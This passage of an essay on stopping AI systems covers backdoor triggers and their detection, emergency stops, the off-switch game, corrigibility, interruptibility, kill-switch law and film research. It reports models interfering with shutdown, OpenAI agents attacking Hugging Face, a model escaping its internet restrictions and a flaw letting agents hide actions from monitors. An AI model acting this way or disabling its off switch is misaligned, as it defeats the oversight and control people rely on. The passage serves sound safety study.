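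Their own way of choosing triggers reduced this to 2.5 per cent. Even then, if such accidents are spread evenly over the vocabulary, a tester could add a random word to each of a hundred instructions in minutes and have about a 92 per cent chance of seeing at least one harmful plan.

An attacker can make accidental activation rarer by requiring several trigger words. *Lethe* (2025) describes backdoors that do nothing unless all of these words appear, in different parts of the prompt. It also describes backdoors triggered by a topic, a writing style or a type of sentence structure. A list of phrases would be little help against these, just as it would have been little help to the people who hired Vandaleur's android, which reacted to heat.

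### Looking inside the model

In *Alien*, Ripley finds Special Order 937 written out on a computer screen. Nobody will find a backdoor in a language model that way, because the model's behaviour depends on millions or billions of unlabelled numbers. But researchers can record the model's internal activity while it processes a sentence and look for patterns that appear only with the trigger.

*LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French research institute Inria, studies a harmless backdoor in which a fixed trigger makes a model that is reading English continue in French or German. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into many smaller components called features. Some features distinguished prompts with the trigger from prompts without it almost perfectly.

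The features that detected the trigger didn't necessarily control the response, so switching them off might not stop the behaviour. Suppressing certain other features did prevent the change of language, and activating some could cause it without the trigger. The researchers also knew the triggers from the start and used them to find the features, whereas someone inspecting a suspect robot wouldn't know the triggers.

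*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) shows how hard it can be for an inspector to find a hidden trigger. In one experiment, the trigger is a prompt that expresses an obsession with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. An existing detection method is to let the suspect model write freely, since it may reproduce some of the material used to plant the backdoor. Only one of the 512 samples it wrote had anything to do with the trigger.

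The researchers then ranked all 512 by a score based on the model's internal activity, and the relevant one came second. It was a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book is called *Goblet of Fire*, which wouldn't have set off the behaviour because it lacks the obsessive tone. The first and third items were meaningless strings of numbers. An inspector who read only the top three would have found one useful clue, which is much better than reading all 512 without knowing what to look for.

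Inspecting a model's internals can save a tester from guessing the exact trigger phrase, because a similar phrase may be enough to show where to search. A robot company that pays to use someone else's model over the internet usually has no access to those internals and would have to ask the supplier to inspect them.

### The red button

The button that stops a factory robot is usually red and mushroom-shaped, on a yellow background. Pressing it forces open contacts in an electrical circuit. The motors get power only while current flows through that circuit, so opening it makes a relay cut the power. Spring-loaded brakes, which the current had been holding off, then clamp the joints. The button stays down until someone releases it, and the robot doesn't move again until someone separately restarts it.

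Engineers sometimes add a short delay before a stop command cuts the power, because a heavy arm that loses power at full speed may keep swinging or drop what it is carrying. During the delay, the safety system uses the motors to brake the arm.

A broken wire has the same effect as pressing the emergency stop button, because either one interrupts the current, so the design is fail-safe, like a train's air brakes. The stop doesn't depend on the machine's understanding or consent, because the signal doesn't pass through the program that decides what the robot does next. A robot with a backdoor therefore stops like any other. M3GAN ignored Gemma's spoken command, but a button that cut the current to her motors would have stopped her.

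The button has to meet only two of the conditions that a stop phrase does. Someone has to reach it in time, and cutting the power has to end the danger. Cutting the power may not make a walking robot safe, since it could fall on someone. Popular Science reports that the German firm Neura Robotics is designing its robots to collapse on themselves if their joints break and they can't keep their balance, because a collapsed robot is safer than a heavy one staggering about.

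An emergency stop on the Binghamton robot could have saved the toy hand, but the trigger would have remained after a restart. Any other robot using the same corrupted settings would also have kept responding to the word.

### When the robot weighs the instruction

A more capable machine might also keep people away from the button. HAL, for example, doesn't need to tamper with its memory modules as long as Bowman is locked outside the ship. Some researchers have therefore asked whether a machine that can choose could have a reason to leave its off switch alone.

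*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) reduces the question to a game between a robot and a person. The robot is considering an action. It can act at once (which includes disabling its off switch), switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to either allow the action or switch it off. The robot aims to get the best result for the person but isn't sure what the person would prefer.

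Suppose there is a probability of 0.6 that the action is worth +10 to the person, and a probability of 0.4 that it is worth −20. The three options then have these average values:

- Acting at once: (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × −20) = −2.
- Switching itself off: 0.
- Deferring to a person who always judges correctly: (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × 0) = 6.

Deferring is the robot's best choice because the person stops the action in exactly the cases where it would do harm. The robot treats the person's decision as information about what is good for the person. Since waiting for the decision loses nothing, the information can't make the robot worse off, and the robot needs neither an instinct for obedience nor a rule against touching the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds whatever the robot believes, as long as the person judges correctly. If the robot thinks the action might be good and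 might be bad, deferring is strictly better than any other choice.

If the robot is certain that the action is worth +10, it has no reason to defer, because it gets 10 whether it acts or defers to a perfect judge. If there is any chance that the person will wrongly press the switch, deferring is worth less than 10, and the robot does better by disabling the switch.

More generally, let *p* be the probability that the action is good and *e* the probability that the person makes the wrong decision, whether the action is good or bad. With the same payoffs, deferring is worth 10*p*(1 − *e*) − 20(1 − *p*)*e*. The table compares this with the robot's other options.

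| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate at which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | about 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | about 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | about 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

The unsure robot in the first row should defer even to someone whose judgement is only a little better than a coin toss. If the person is worse than that, its best option is to switch itself off. The robot in the third row should ignore anyone who makes more than about two mistakes in a hundred, which includes most people.

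A machine is sometimes right to ignore a person who tries to stop it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. But a robot that is wrongly certain, as M3GAN is about what Cady needs, reasons the same way as the car.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a robot made too unsure of itself keeps stopping to ask and isn't much use. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in a different version of the game. When the person's judgement is imperfect, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain, and even then it may not.

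The game also assumes that the robot is trying to benefit the person at the switch. A hidden lethal command breaks this assumption. Ash works for the company, so Ripley's wish to stop him is no evidence of whether the company would want him to stop. He might defer to the company for the same reasons the robot in the game defers to the person at the switch, but that would not make the crew any safer.

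### Correction, and what a machine learns from it

Nate Soares and colleagues named the wider problem in *Corrigibility* (2015). They call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, even though an agent pursuing a goal normally has reason to resist being shut down or changed. A corrigible system would tolerate being switched off, would not deceive its programmers, and would repair a broken off switch or tell someone about it. HAL fails this standard before it kills anyone, because it spies on the conversation about disconnecting it.

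Soares and colleagues tried to adjust an agent's goals so that it would allow a shutdown and otherwise behave normally. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best result was an agent that was indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. Such an agent would have no reason to disable the switch or to protect it. The off-switch game was partly an attempt to improve on this result.

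Their definition gives the system's creators the authority to correct it. By that standard, the Host on the Titanic are almost perfectly corrigible, but only by Capricorn. Corrigibility protects people from a machine with mistaken aims, but not from whoever is entitled to correct it.

A machine that learns from experience may also learn to avoid being stopped, even if nobody programmed it to do so. Suppose a hospital robot earns points for delivering meals, and a nurse stops it whenever it speeds past the children's ward. The staff want it to slow down, but it may instead learn to take a corridor with no nurses, because it scores better when nobody interrupts it.

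*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) sets out conditions under which a learning agent will not learn to prevent or seek interruptions. Roughly, as *Interruptibility* (Yudkowsky, 2017) explains, the agent should learn from an interruption as if it had received exactly the reward it expected. The nurse's intervention then does not affect the agent's score, so the empty corridor is no more attractive than before.

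Some existing learning methods already let an agent be stopped without teaching it to avoid being stopped. A Q-learning agent values an action by the best that could follow it, so being stopped afterwards doesn't lower the value. An agent that uses a related method, Sarsa, learns from what actually followed, so interruptions can affect what it learns. Orseau and Armstrong show how to modify Sarsa to prevent this. Newspapers called their work Google's "big red button", after a phrase in the paper, but keeping an agent from learning to avoid the button is harder than installing one.

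Language models have made the question more practical. In some experiments they have interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, although the results depend heavily on their instructions.

### Halting an AI company's models

In 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had to halt its most advanced models more than once. Such a model has no single body or power cable. Many copies can run at once, some in training, others in tests or helping the company's researchers, so somebody has to decide which to stop.

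The first large halt followed an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents (models that can use tools and take actions by themselves) attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI then stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters for any work that let them execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It built a more restricted way to run code and reviewed each piece of work before letting it resume. It also paused one form of training for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. In mid-August many jobs were still waiting for safer environments, and the company said the changes had caused significant costs and delays.

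OpenAI described this as temporarily slowing the pace of scaling. It also introduced a rule for smaller halts, under which software monitors the models' activity and should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If the staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the training run or test immediately, according to Fortune (2026). The rule sensibly puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. But an agent can do a great deal in a few minutes, so an hour is a long time to wait, and it would be far too long for a robot holding a knife. According to Help Net Security, the monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

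OpenAI says in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* that it paused access to a model staff were using for long tasks, after it failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. The company restored limited access once it had added new tests and closer monitoring. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. That would be expected given that there are too many possible hidden phrases to test, even though nobody had planted anything in this model.

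In September, a model in training got around its internet restrictions, and OpenAI stopped that training run. It then also decided to "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. ("Inference" means running a trained model.) Before ending the pause, OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap and do more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It also said it would not resume training the model involved. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* counted this as the company's second pause in three months.

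People at OpenAI paused these models by withdrawing their tools or ending their runs, not by telling them to stop, so the pause was more like an emergency stop than a stop phrase. But a factory worker can press an emergency stop without knowing what has gone wrong, whereas OpenAI had to find out which activities were dangerous and decide when it was safe to restart them. The company also judged whether it had met its own conditions, even though it had made the models.

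OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, The Straits Times reported later that month in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company had barred internet access and set teams of AI agents to try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI said it had fixed.

METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that evaluate AI safety, had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. They reported several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The 30-minute rule would not have helped there, because it starts with an alert. OpenAI told the groups it had since patched every vulnerability affecting the safeguards it was using, but the groups said they had not verified the fixes.

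## What research shows about films and beliefs about AI

Commentators often assume that film scenes in which a character tries to talk a robot out of killing someone shape what the public believes about AI. Researchers have tested several times whether such stories change how dangerous people think AI is, with mixed results. They have done very little work on whether the stories change how easily people think someone could stop a dangerous AI.

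Films are a common source of ideas about AI. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports a July 2019 survey of 10,005 people in eight countries, in which 40 per cent said they had learned about AI from films or television shows. Social media (45 per cent) and television reports (42 per cent) were slightly more common sources, while only 13 per cent mentioned their own use of products containing AI. That 13 per cent is probably much higher now, since ChatGPT did not appear until 2022. People who learn about AI from a film do not necessarily believe what happens in it.

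### How a film could change a belief

The oldest explanation is cultivation, the idea that repeated exposure to similar stories gradually shapes people's beliefs about the real world. The communication researcher George Gerbner developed it in the 1970s. He argued that people who watched a lot of television, with its many murders, came to overestimate their own risk of encountering violence.

Cultivation theory makes a clear prediction only if stories are consistent. Many films show a robot turning on people, so heavy viewers might come to expect real robots to do the same. But a stop phrase works on Gort, fails on M3GAN and gets the Doctor three answers from a Host, so someone who had seen all three stories would have no single pattern to absorb.

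A single story might be enough to change a viewer's beliefs if the viewer is absorbed in it. The psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock called this state "transportation" and argued that people in it are too caught up to raise objections. In one of their experiments, published in 2000, people read about a psychiatric patient who murders a child in a shopping mall. Readers who were more absorbed held beliefs about the real world that were closer to those the story implied.

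A film could also affect people who know it is nonsense. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1973 that people often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Someone who has seen only the trailer for M3GAN might, when wondering whether household robots are dangerous, think of its fictional robot before any of the millions of real robot vacuum cleaners.

### People who have seen more robot films

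Two surveys found that people who had seen more robot films were less afraid of robots, the opposite of what would be expected if frightening films caused that fear.

Riek, Adams and Robinson (2011), in *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them*, asked 287 people which of twelve robot films they had seen and gave them a standard questionnaire on negative attitudes to robots. People who had seen more of the films had less negative attitudes. The correlation was −0.28, so film-watching accounted for about 8 per cent of the variation in attitudes.

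The researchers classed half of the films, including *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as showing robots in a bad light. Having seen any one of these made no detectable difference to people's attitudes toward robots. People who had seen any of three sympathetic films, *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* and *Wall-E*, had slightly better attitudes, but each film accounted for less than 2 per cent of the variation.

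Technology enthusiasts may already like robots and also watch more robot films. A survey would then find that film-watching goes with liking robots, even if no film had changed anyone's mind. Riek and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and their sample makes it more likely. Almost half of the participants were at a London event where people dress up to see an unannounced film, in this case *Blade Runner*, and they filled in the questionnaire on their way into a room with a robot in it.

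The other survey, *The Hollywood robot syndrome* (Sundar, Waddell and Jung, 2016), covered 379 older adults with an average age of 66. The researchers wanted to know whether older people would accept robots as carers. They asked participants to recall up to three films featuring a robot, and those who recalled more were less anxious about robots. Waddell told Penn State's news service that this held whatever the robots were like (*Hooray for Hollywood robots*). Participants who recalled a robot that seemed human or aroused sympathy had even more positive attitudes.

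Every participant named at least one film. Of these participants, 160 named one, 129 named two and 90 named three. The survey therefore compares people who remember one robot film with people who remember two or three, and it can't show how either group differs from people who have never seen any. It also counts the films people remember rather than the films they have seen. Someone who finds robots appealing will probably remember more robot films, and someone who hated *The Terminator* may not have thought of it since seeing it.

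Paul Brewer and colleagues reported in 2022 that Americans who watched more science fiction were more supportive of AI. This may be because people who like technology watch more science fiction. But David Kirby, who studies science in film, has suggested that a film can make an invention attractive even while warning against it. His example is *The Lawnmower Man* (1992), a horror film about virtual reality that made people enthusiastic about developing the technology. A viewer of *Companion* might likewise be appalled by Josh and still want an android.

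### The "killer robots" experiments

A dispute about real weapons led to more direct tests. In 2013 a group of charities launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which seeks a ban on autonomous weapons (those that choose and attack targets without a human decision). Critics accused it of frightening the public with images from films.

Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts, tested whether the label frightened anyone. She used the polling company YouGov to question 1,000 Americans. Half of them read about "autonomous weapons" and the other half about "killer robots". She reported on the blog Duck of Minerva that the wording made almost no difference. Nearly 40 per cent of Americans strongly opposed such weapons, and a majority supported the idea of a campaign to ban them, whatever the question called them. (Campaigners had told her that the label was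 mainly for attracting the press.)

With 500 people in each group, a gap smaller than about six percentage points couldn't have been distinguished from chance, so the label may have had a small effect. It clearly didn't have the large effect the critics had in mind.

In 2018, Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young published a broader test in *International Studies Quarterly*, this time looking at films rather than a label. According to their summary for the politics site Good Authority, they asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons and about which well-known science fiction films and series they had seen. Half got the film questions first, so that they would have fictional robots in mind when they answered the questions about weapons.

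This reminder had no significant effect on the sample as a whole, and neither did the phrase "killer robots". But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and the reminder made their opposition stronger. Young and Carpenter call the effect strong, but found it only among the most devoted viewers.

The link between viewing and opposition has the same weakness as the two robot surveys, because people choose what they watch. The effect of the reminder is better evidence, since viewers didn't choose whether they got the film questions first. It fits the idea that people reason from examples that come to mind, and fans have more examples. However, it shows only that thinking about films can strengthen a fan's opposition on the day of a survey, not that films created the opposition. The effect also appeared in one part of the sample and not in the whole,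 which makes it more likely to be a fluke, so I would want to see it repeated before relying on it.

Young and Carpenter also let people explain their views in their own words. Few mentioned science fiction. Most gave moral or tactical reasons for not leaving a decision to kill to a machine. Young and Carpenter conclude that the public fears the weapons themselves. They are probably right about most people, though a film can influence someone who doesn't cite it as a reason.

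### Watching a whole film

A more direct way to test a film's effect is to assign viewers at random. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues did this with 56 people, most of them women in their early twenties. Twenty-nine watched *Robot and Frank* (2012), about an ageing jewel thief with a failing memory whose son gives him a robot carer. The other 27 watched *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2012), a film without robots about a man who claims to have built a time machine.

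Afterwards, those who had seen the robot film had a much clearer idea of what a robot carer might do, by a full point on a five-point scale. Two weeks later, the difference was still 0.97 points.

The film's viewers were not noticeably more willing to use a robot carer. They scored 0.16 higher on a five-point scale, a difference well within what chance would produce. Appel and colleagues propose that the film had an indirect effect. It gave people a clearer idea of robot carers, those with a clearer idea felt more comfortable with them, and those who felt more comfortable were more willing to use one. They estimate that this indirect effect added about 0.3 points to willingness.

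Only the first step in that chain is experimental. The researchers controlled who saw the film but not who felt comfortable with robots, and people who are comfortable with robots would be more willing to use one whether or not they had seen it. Appel and colleagues also suggest that knowing more about a new technology may put some people off, which would help explain the small overall effect. The sample is too small to settle the question, because an experiment with fewer than thirty people in each group can reliably detect only a fairly large effect.

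The results don't give absorption much support either. The two films were equally absorbing, scoring about 5.2 out of 7, and more absorbed viewers didn't respond differently to the robot. Appel and colleagues describe earlier work by David Rapp and colleagues that gives a reason to expect science fiction to influence people less than a story set in a shopping mall. People use information from stories when they answer questions about the real world, but they use it less when the story is fantastical. They may find it easier to keep what they learn about Kepler-22b separate from everything else they know.

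*Robot and Frank* is also very different from *M3GAN*. Frank's robot wants him to eat better, and although he trains it as a burglar, it never hurts anyone. Near the end it urges Frank to wipe its memory so that nobody can use the recordings against him. A viewer could reasonably conclude that a robot will help you to switch it off. Appel and colleagues didn't ask participants about that, and they accept that a film about dangerous technology might have had the opposite effect on participants' attitudes.

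### What people can picture and what they expect

The most recent study suggests that whether films make people afraid may be too narrow a question. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, 30 in 2021–22 and 30 in 2024–25. None was studying science or technology, and only 15 said they liked science fiction. The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and separately asked what they thought would really happen.

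Students readily described bad futures, such as wars against machines and robot dictatorships. About a third sometimes just named a film and assumed the interviewer would know what they meant. Fifty of the 60 brought up science fiction without a prompt. One said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Eight students said science fiction hadn't influenced them, but seven of those eight had mentioned it in the interview. This is a reason for caution about Young and Carpenter's finding that their respondents rarely cited films.

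The descriptions of good futures were shorter and vaguer. They mostly involved better healthcare and less housework, with robots cooking and washing up. One student looked forward to controlling everything in the house by voice. These futures therefore include both robot servants and spoken commands, but nobody needs a command to stop a robot.

Most students didn't expect the bad futures to come true. They thought films exaggerated real problems, and they put the worst outcomes a century or two away. A few reacted against the films' gloom and became more optimistic about AI. Vicsek and Pinter also point out that people may dismiss a real danger because it sounds like a film plot. Films would then make AI seem safer to some viewers, the opposite of what critics of the genre usually fear.

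The interviews show what these students could imagine and how they talked about it. They can't show that films caused it, because there was no comparison group of students who had grown up without robot films, and such a group would be hard to find. The students were also young, educated and from one city. Still, the distinction between imagining and expecting helps make sense of the other results. *Robot and Frank* gave people a clearer picture of a robot carer without noticeably changing what they wanted to do about one, and most of the Budapest students could describe a robot war without expecting it.

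By the second round of interviews, many students had used ChatGPT or a similar program and relied less on films when they talked about AI. The other film studies all predate ChatGPT, so their results may no longer hold, especially for people who now talk to an AI every day.

### Why the results disagree

Young and Carpenter found that heavy viewers were more opposed to a technology, while the surveys by Riek and by Sundar found that viewers were more comfortable with one. These findings may not conflict, because Young and Carpenter asked about weapons that kill people, while Sundar and colleagues were interested in robots that remind people to take their pills. Someone who has seen twenty robot films could be happy to have a robot at home and still oppose arming robots.

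Counting films also lumps together very different robots. A person who has seen *The Terminator* has probably seen *Star Wars* too, and may have come away frightened of one machine and fond of another. If the two effects cancel out, a survey will show no effect even though both films had one. The kind of robot seems to matter at least a little, because more sympathetic robots were associated with better attitudes in both surveys. None of this research randomly assigned people to see a threatening robot on film, which would be the obvious way to test whether such films cause fear.

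Cultivation is supposed to take years, but the longest gap between film and questionnaire in any of these studies was about two weeks. The surveys cover a lifetime of viewing, but they can't separate the films' effects from differences in who watches them. To test cultivation properly, researchers would have to question the same people repeatedly for years and see whether their viewing changed before their opinions did.

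On this evidence, robot films probably give people images and examples they remember. The claim that these films have made the general public afraid of AI has much less support.

### Could someone just switch it off?

Pollsters have recently asked people about switching off AI, but usually not whether they think it would work. The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters in the United States in June for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Of these, 86 per cent agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 6 per cent disagreed. Support was 83 per cent among Republicans and 88 per cent among Democrats, and was lowest among people under 35, at 74 per cent.

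These answers show what voters want. One person might agree because an off switch sounds like an easy precaution, and another because they doubt anyone could stop these systems today. The question didn't say what the switch would be, so some people may have pictured a red button and others a law. People also tend to agree with statements pollsters read to them, particularly when the statement has no obvious downside, so true support may be somewhat lower.

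For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 people with training or experience in machine learning what they believed about AI, and 35 per cent agreed that "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly." On a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), academics averaged 2.93, people in industry 2.71 and AI safety researchers 1.29, although there were only about ten safety researchers.

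People who agreed with the statement also tended to think that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own. The two beliefs are consistent, since a tool without goals has no reason to stop people from switching it off. M3GAN does have a reason, and so does the robot in the off-switch game when it is certain that it is right. Field emailed about 1,090 people and roughly one in ten replied, so his percentages may not represent the profession. He also didn't ask what films anyone had seen.

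Confidence in human control seems to be a minor reason why some members of the public dismiss the danger of AI. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examined the reasons Americans gave for rejecting a 2023 statement, signed by many AI researchers, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Of those who rejected it, 8.8 per cent said that AI would be under our control. Others may have believed this without mentioning it.

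A 2026 experiment by Hou, Hao and colleagues, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, comes closest to testing whether someone can change this belief. They recruited Americans online and analysed responses from 815 of them. Each participant answered questions about AI before and after reading several pages about it. The questions about losing control included whether, once AI systems are advanced enough, "humans may no longer be able to turn them off".

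Most participants read neutral explanations of either chatbots or the programs that recommend films and products. Some versions described these systems in human terms, as thinking and making decisions, and others did not. The wording had little or no effect on people's views. Views changed substantially in a separate group of 97, who read extracts from published articles that warned of catastrophe. One of these compared the power of AI to that of nuclear weapons.

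The first result matches Carpenter's finding that calling a weapon a killer robot changed few minds. An explicit warning did change minds, at least until participants filled in the second questionnaire. Hou and colleagues combined the answer about turning AI off with other answers about human control, so the experiment doesn't show how much beliefs about turning AI off changed. It is also unclear whether a film's effect is closer to that of the wording or the warning. *M3GAN* vividly depicts a machine that won't switch off, but it doesn't argue that real machines will be like that, and people watch it to be frightened.

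### The hidden order and the stop phrase

None of these studies measured the effect of a hidden command or a stop phrase separately. Riek and colleagues included *2001* in their list of films, and Sundar and colleagues found that *Forbidden Planet* was one of the films people recalled most, but both teams asked about robots in general. Any claim about how this plot affects viewers is therefore an inference from research on robot films more broadly.

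The inference is less certain than it looks, because the villain in a story about a secret order is whoever gave it. Someone who remembers *Alien* may come away distrusting companies more than androids. A questionnaire about negative attitudes to robots would not measure this, and its results might suggest that the film had no effect. The themes that Vicsek and Pinter list from the Budapest students' bad futures include uprisings, machine dictatorship and people becoming unnecessary, but not a machine that kills because a person secretly told it to. If that reflects what most people remember, stories in which a human gives the order may have had less effect than stories in which the robot rebels.

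The effect of stop phrases on viewers' beliefs is even harder to predict. Seeing one work might reassure viewers that every machine has one, and seeing one fail might persuade them that nothing can stop a machine. Or they might treat the phrase as a plot device, like a magic spell, and draw no conclusion about real machines.

Researchers could test whether a scene with a spoken stop phrase changes what viewers believe about real robots. They could show three groups different versions of the same scene: one in which the phrase works, one in which the android ignores it, and one in which nobody tries it. They could then ask viewers how likely it is that someone could stop a real household robot by speaking to it, by pressing a button or by calling the manufacturer, and ask again a month later. They could show a fourth group a version revealing that the manufacturer ordered the attack, to see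 whether those viewers blame the robot less.

To have a good chance of detecting a small effect, such an experiment would need about 400 people in each group, or 1,600 altogether, compared with the 56 who watched a film in the study by Appel and colleagues. Showing a three-minute clip online would make this affordable. A clip that short would still not test cultivation, since nobody expects three minutes to have the same effect as a lifetime of films.

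## The kill switch in public debate, law and robot design

Boats and lawnmowers have had kill switches for decades, so a politician who calls for an AI kill switch isn't necessarily drawing on robot films. To show that fiction influenced a campaign or a law, someone has to ask the people involved or find them citing it. Few sources do either, and the most thorough of them is about campaigners who were trying to keep films out of the discussion.

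### Campaigners and the Terminator

Charli Carpenter, who also ran the "killer robots" surveys, interviewed leading campaigners against autonomous weapons and observed their events for *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016). Her account for general readers is *The SkyNet factor* (Good Authority, 2014). A group of scientists and philosophers worried about these weapons asked established disarmament charities for help. The charities refused because they feared that people would dismiss the issue as science fiction or accuse them of whipping up Hollywood-style fears. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots did not start until April 2013.

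This is a documented case of fiction holding the campaign back. However, the evidence comes from campaigners' own explanations to a researcher who was defending them against critics. Charities also turn down causes for many reasons, so films may not be the only cause.

When the campaign began, its members adopted the name that journalists were already using. Marc Garlasco, a veteran disarmament campaigner, explained the choice by citing advice from a *Game of Thrones* character, "if someone calls you a name you make it your armor." Otherwise they mostly avoided fiction. Their mascot was a friendly robot called David Wreckham. Mary Wareham, who coordinated the campaign, said that they told reporters in their first press release, "we're not talking about the Terminator". With governments, campaigners talked about "fully autonomous weapons" and "meaningful human control".

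At a United Nations meeting on killer robots in Geneva in May 2014, no campaigner mentioned *RoboCop* or *The Terminator* when arguing from the floor. According to Good Authority, the speakers who did bring up science fiction supported the weapons and wanted to make the campaign against them look hysterical. One expert opened his slides with a picture from *Terminator 2* and promised to be objective instead of demonizing the technology. The Wall Street Journal ran the headline "It's Judgment Day for Killer Robots at the UN" above a still from *RoboCop*.

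Carpenter, in *Friday Nerd Blegging*, suggests that a joke about a film can also calm an ugly argument and remind opponents that they enjoy the same stories. Reynolds (2023) describes how American defence officials refer to popular culture when they explain what is at stake with AI. This shows that they find films useful for explaining a policy, though they might have chosen the same policy without them.

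The campaign's main demand is that a person control each decision to attack, before the weapon fires. That has little in common with a stop phrase such as Helen Benson's, which she delivers to Gort after it has already killed two people.

### How a paper about learning became a kill switch

In June 2016 the press began covering *Safely Interruptible Agents*, in which Orseau and Armstrong asked how to keep a machine from learning to avoid interruptions. TechRadar's *Don't panic* reported that Google was building a "kill switch" for dangerous AI and called the news "comforting". eWeek compared the systems that would have the switch to HAL 9000. Allen's *Google Building "Big Red Button" to Prevent Skynet* referred to the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. The World Economic Forum's *Now scientists are building a 'kill switch' for Artificial Intelligence* (2016) began with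 Will Smith in *I, Robot*.

Fiction clearly influenced this coverage, because the articles name the films. Gizmodo Australia joked that the researchers "have seen the same movies you have", which is probably true but doesn't show that fiction influenced their choice of problem. It also noted that the paper kept to simple examples, such as robots working in a factory.

The coverage also made the result sound much stronger than it was. Motherboard's *Google researchers have come up with an AI kill switch* explained the method fairly well. An interruption temporarily changes what the machine does, and the machine treats the change as if it were its own decision. But the article concluded that a safely interruptible AI "can always be shut down, no matter what". The proof is about what certain machines learn from being interrupted, and doesn't guarantee that anyone can reach the button or that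 its wire is intact.

HAL is a poor comparison for a similar reason. It resists disconnection to protect its mission, not because it learned to resist from earlier interruptions.

### Four legal texts

Lawmakers have since put stop requirements into several texts, which differ in who has to be able to stop what.

| Text | Who must be able to stop it | What they must be able to stop | Legal force |
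|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament resolution, 2017 | Not specified; the designer builds the switch | A robot | Voluntary recommendation |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | The developer, and the operator of the computers used for training | The largest AI models | None; the governor vetoed it |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People assigned to oversee the system | A "high-risk" AI system in use | Law, applying from December 2027 or August 2028 |
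| AI Kill Switch Act, 2026 | The company, which the US government could order to act | The costliest commercial AI systems | A bill, introduced in July 2026 |

Only the first, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), refers to fiction. It opens with Frankenstein's monster, the golem and Čapek's robots. It prints Asimov's Laws in a footnote and adds that they must be aimed at the people who design, make and operate robots, because nobody can convert them into machine code.

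The kill switch appears far from those stories, in an annex, as one of thirteen recommendations to designers. They should include "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)", and the text doesn't connect this with any story. "Obvious" also suggests a switch that anyone can find, unlike a secret phrase. Journalists made the connection to fiction. After a committee vote in January 2017, one report was headlined *Robots need 'kill switches', warn Euro MPs* (2017), and Silicon Republic put the recommendation under the heading "Making sure Blade Runner doesn't happen".

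Two less famous lines in the annex are closer to the plots of these films. The first is that robots should be identifiable as robots, which would have exposed Ash and let Iris know that she was one. The second is that users may not modify a robot so that it can function as a weapon, which is what Luther does in *Runaway*.

#### The developer's switch

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, usually known as SB 1047, would have required a developer to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before it began training a very large model. The shutdown had to cover the training and every copy of the model the developer controlled, but not copies of a published model that other people ran on their own computers. It would have covered the program that escapes into the company's system in *Subservience*, unless the program had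 then moved to a system belonging to someone else.

The bill also provided a second way to stop a training run. Companies that rent out large groups of computers would have had to be able to shut down those a customer was using for the run, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. If a developer refused to stop a run or had lost control of it, the rental company might still have been able to shut it down.

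Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and so could give the public "a false sense of security". California's next law on advanced AI, SB 53 of 2025, requires safety plans and reports of serious incidents but no shutdown capability.

#### The overseer's switch

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers AI systems that the law classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. Suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them, and organisations that use them must assign people with the training and authority to do so. Where appropriate, those people must be able to interrupt the system through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

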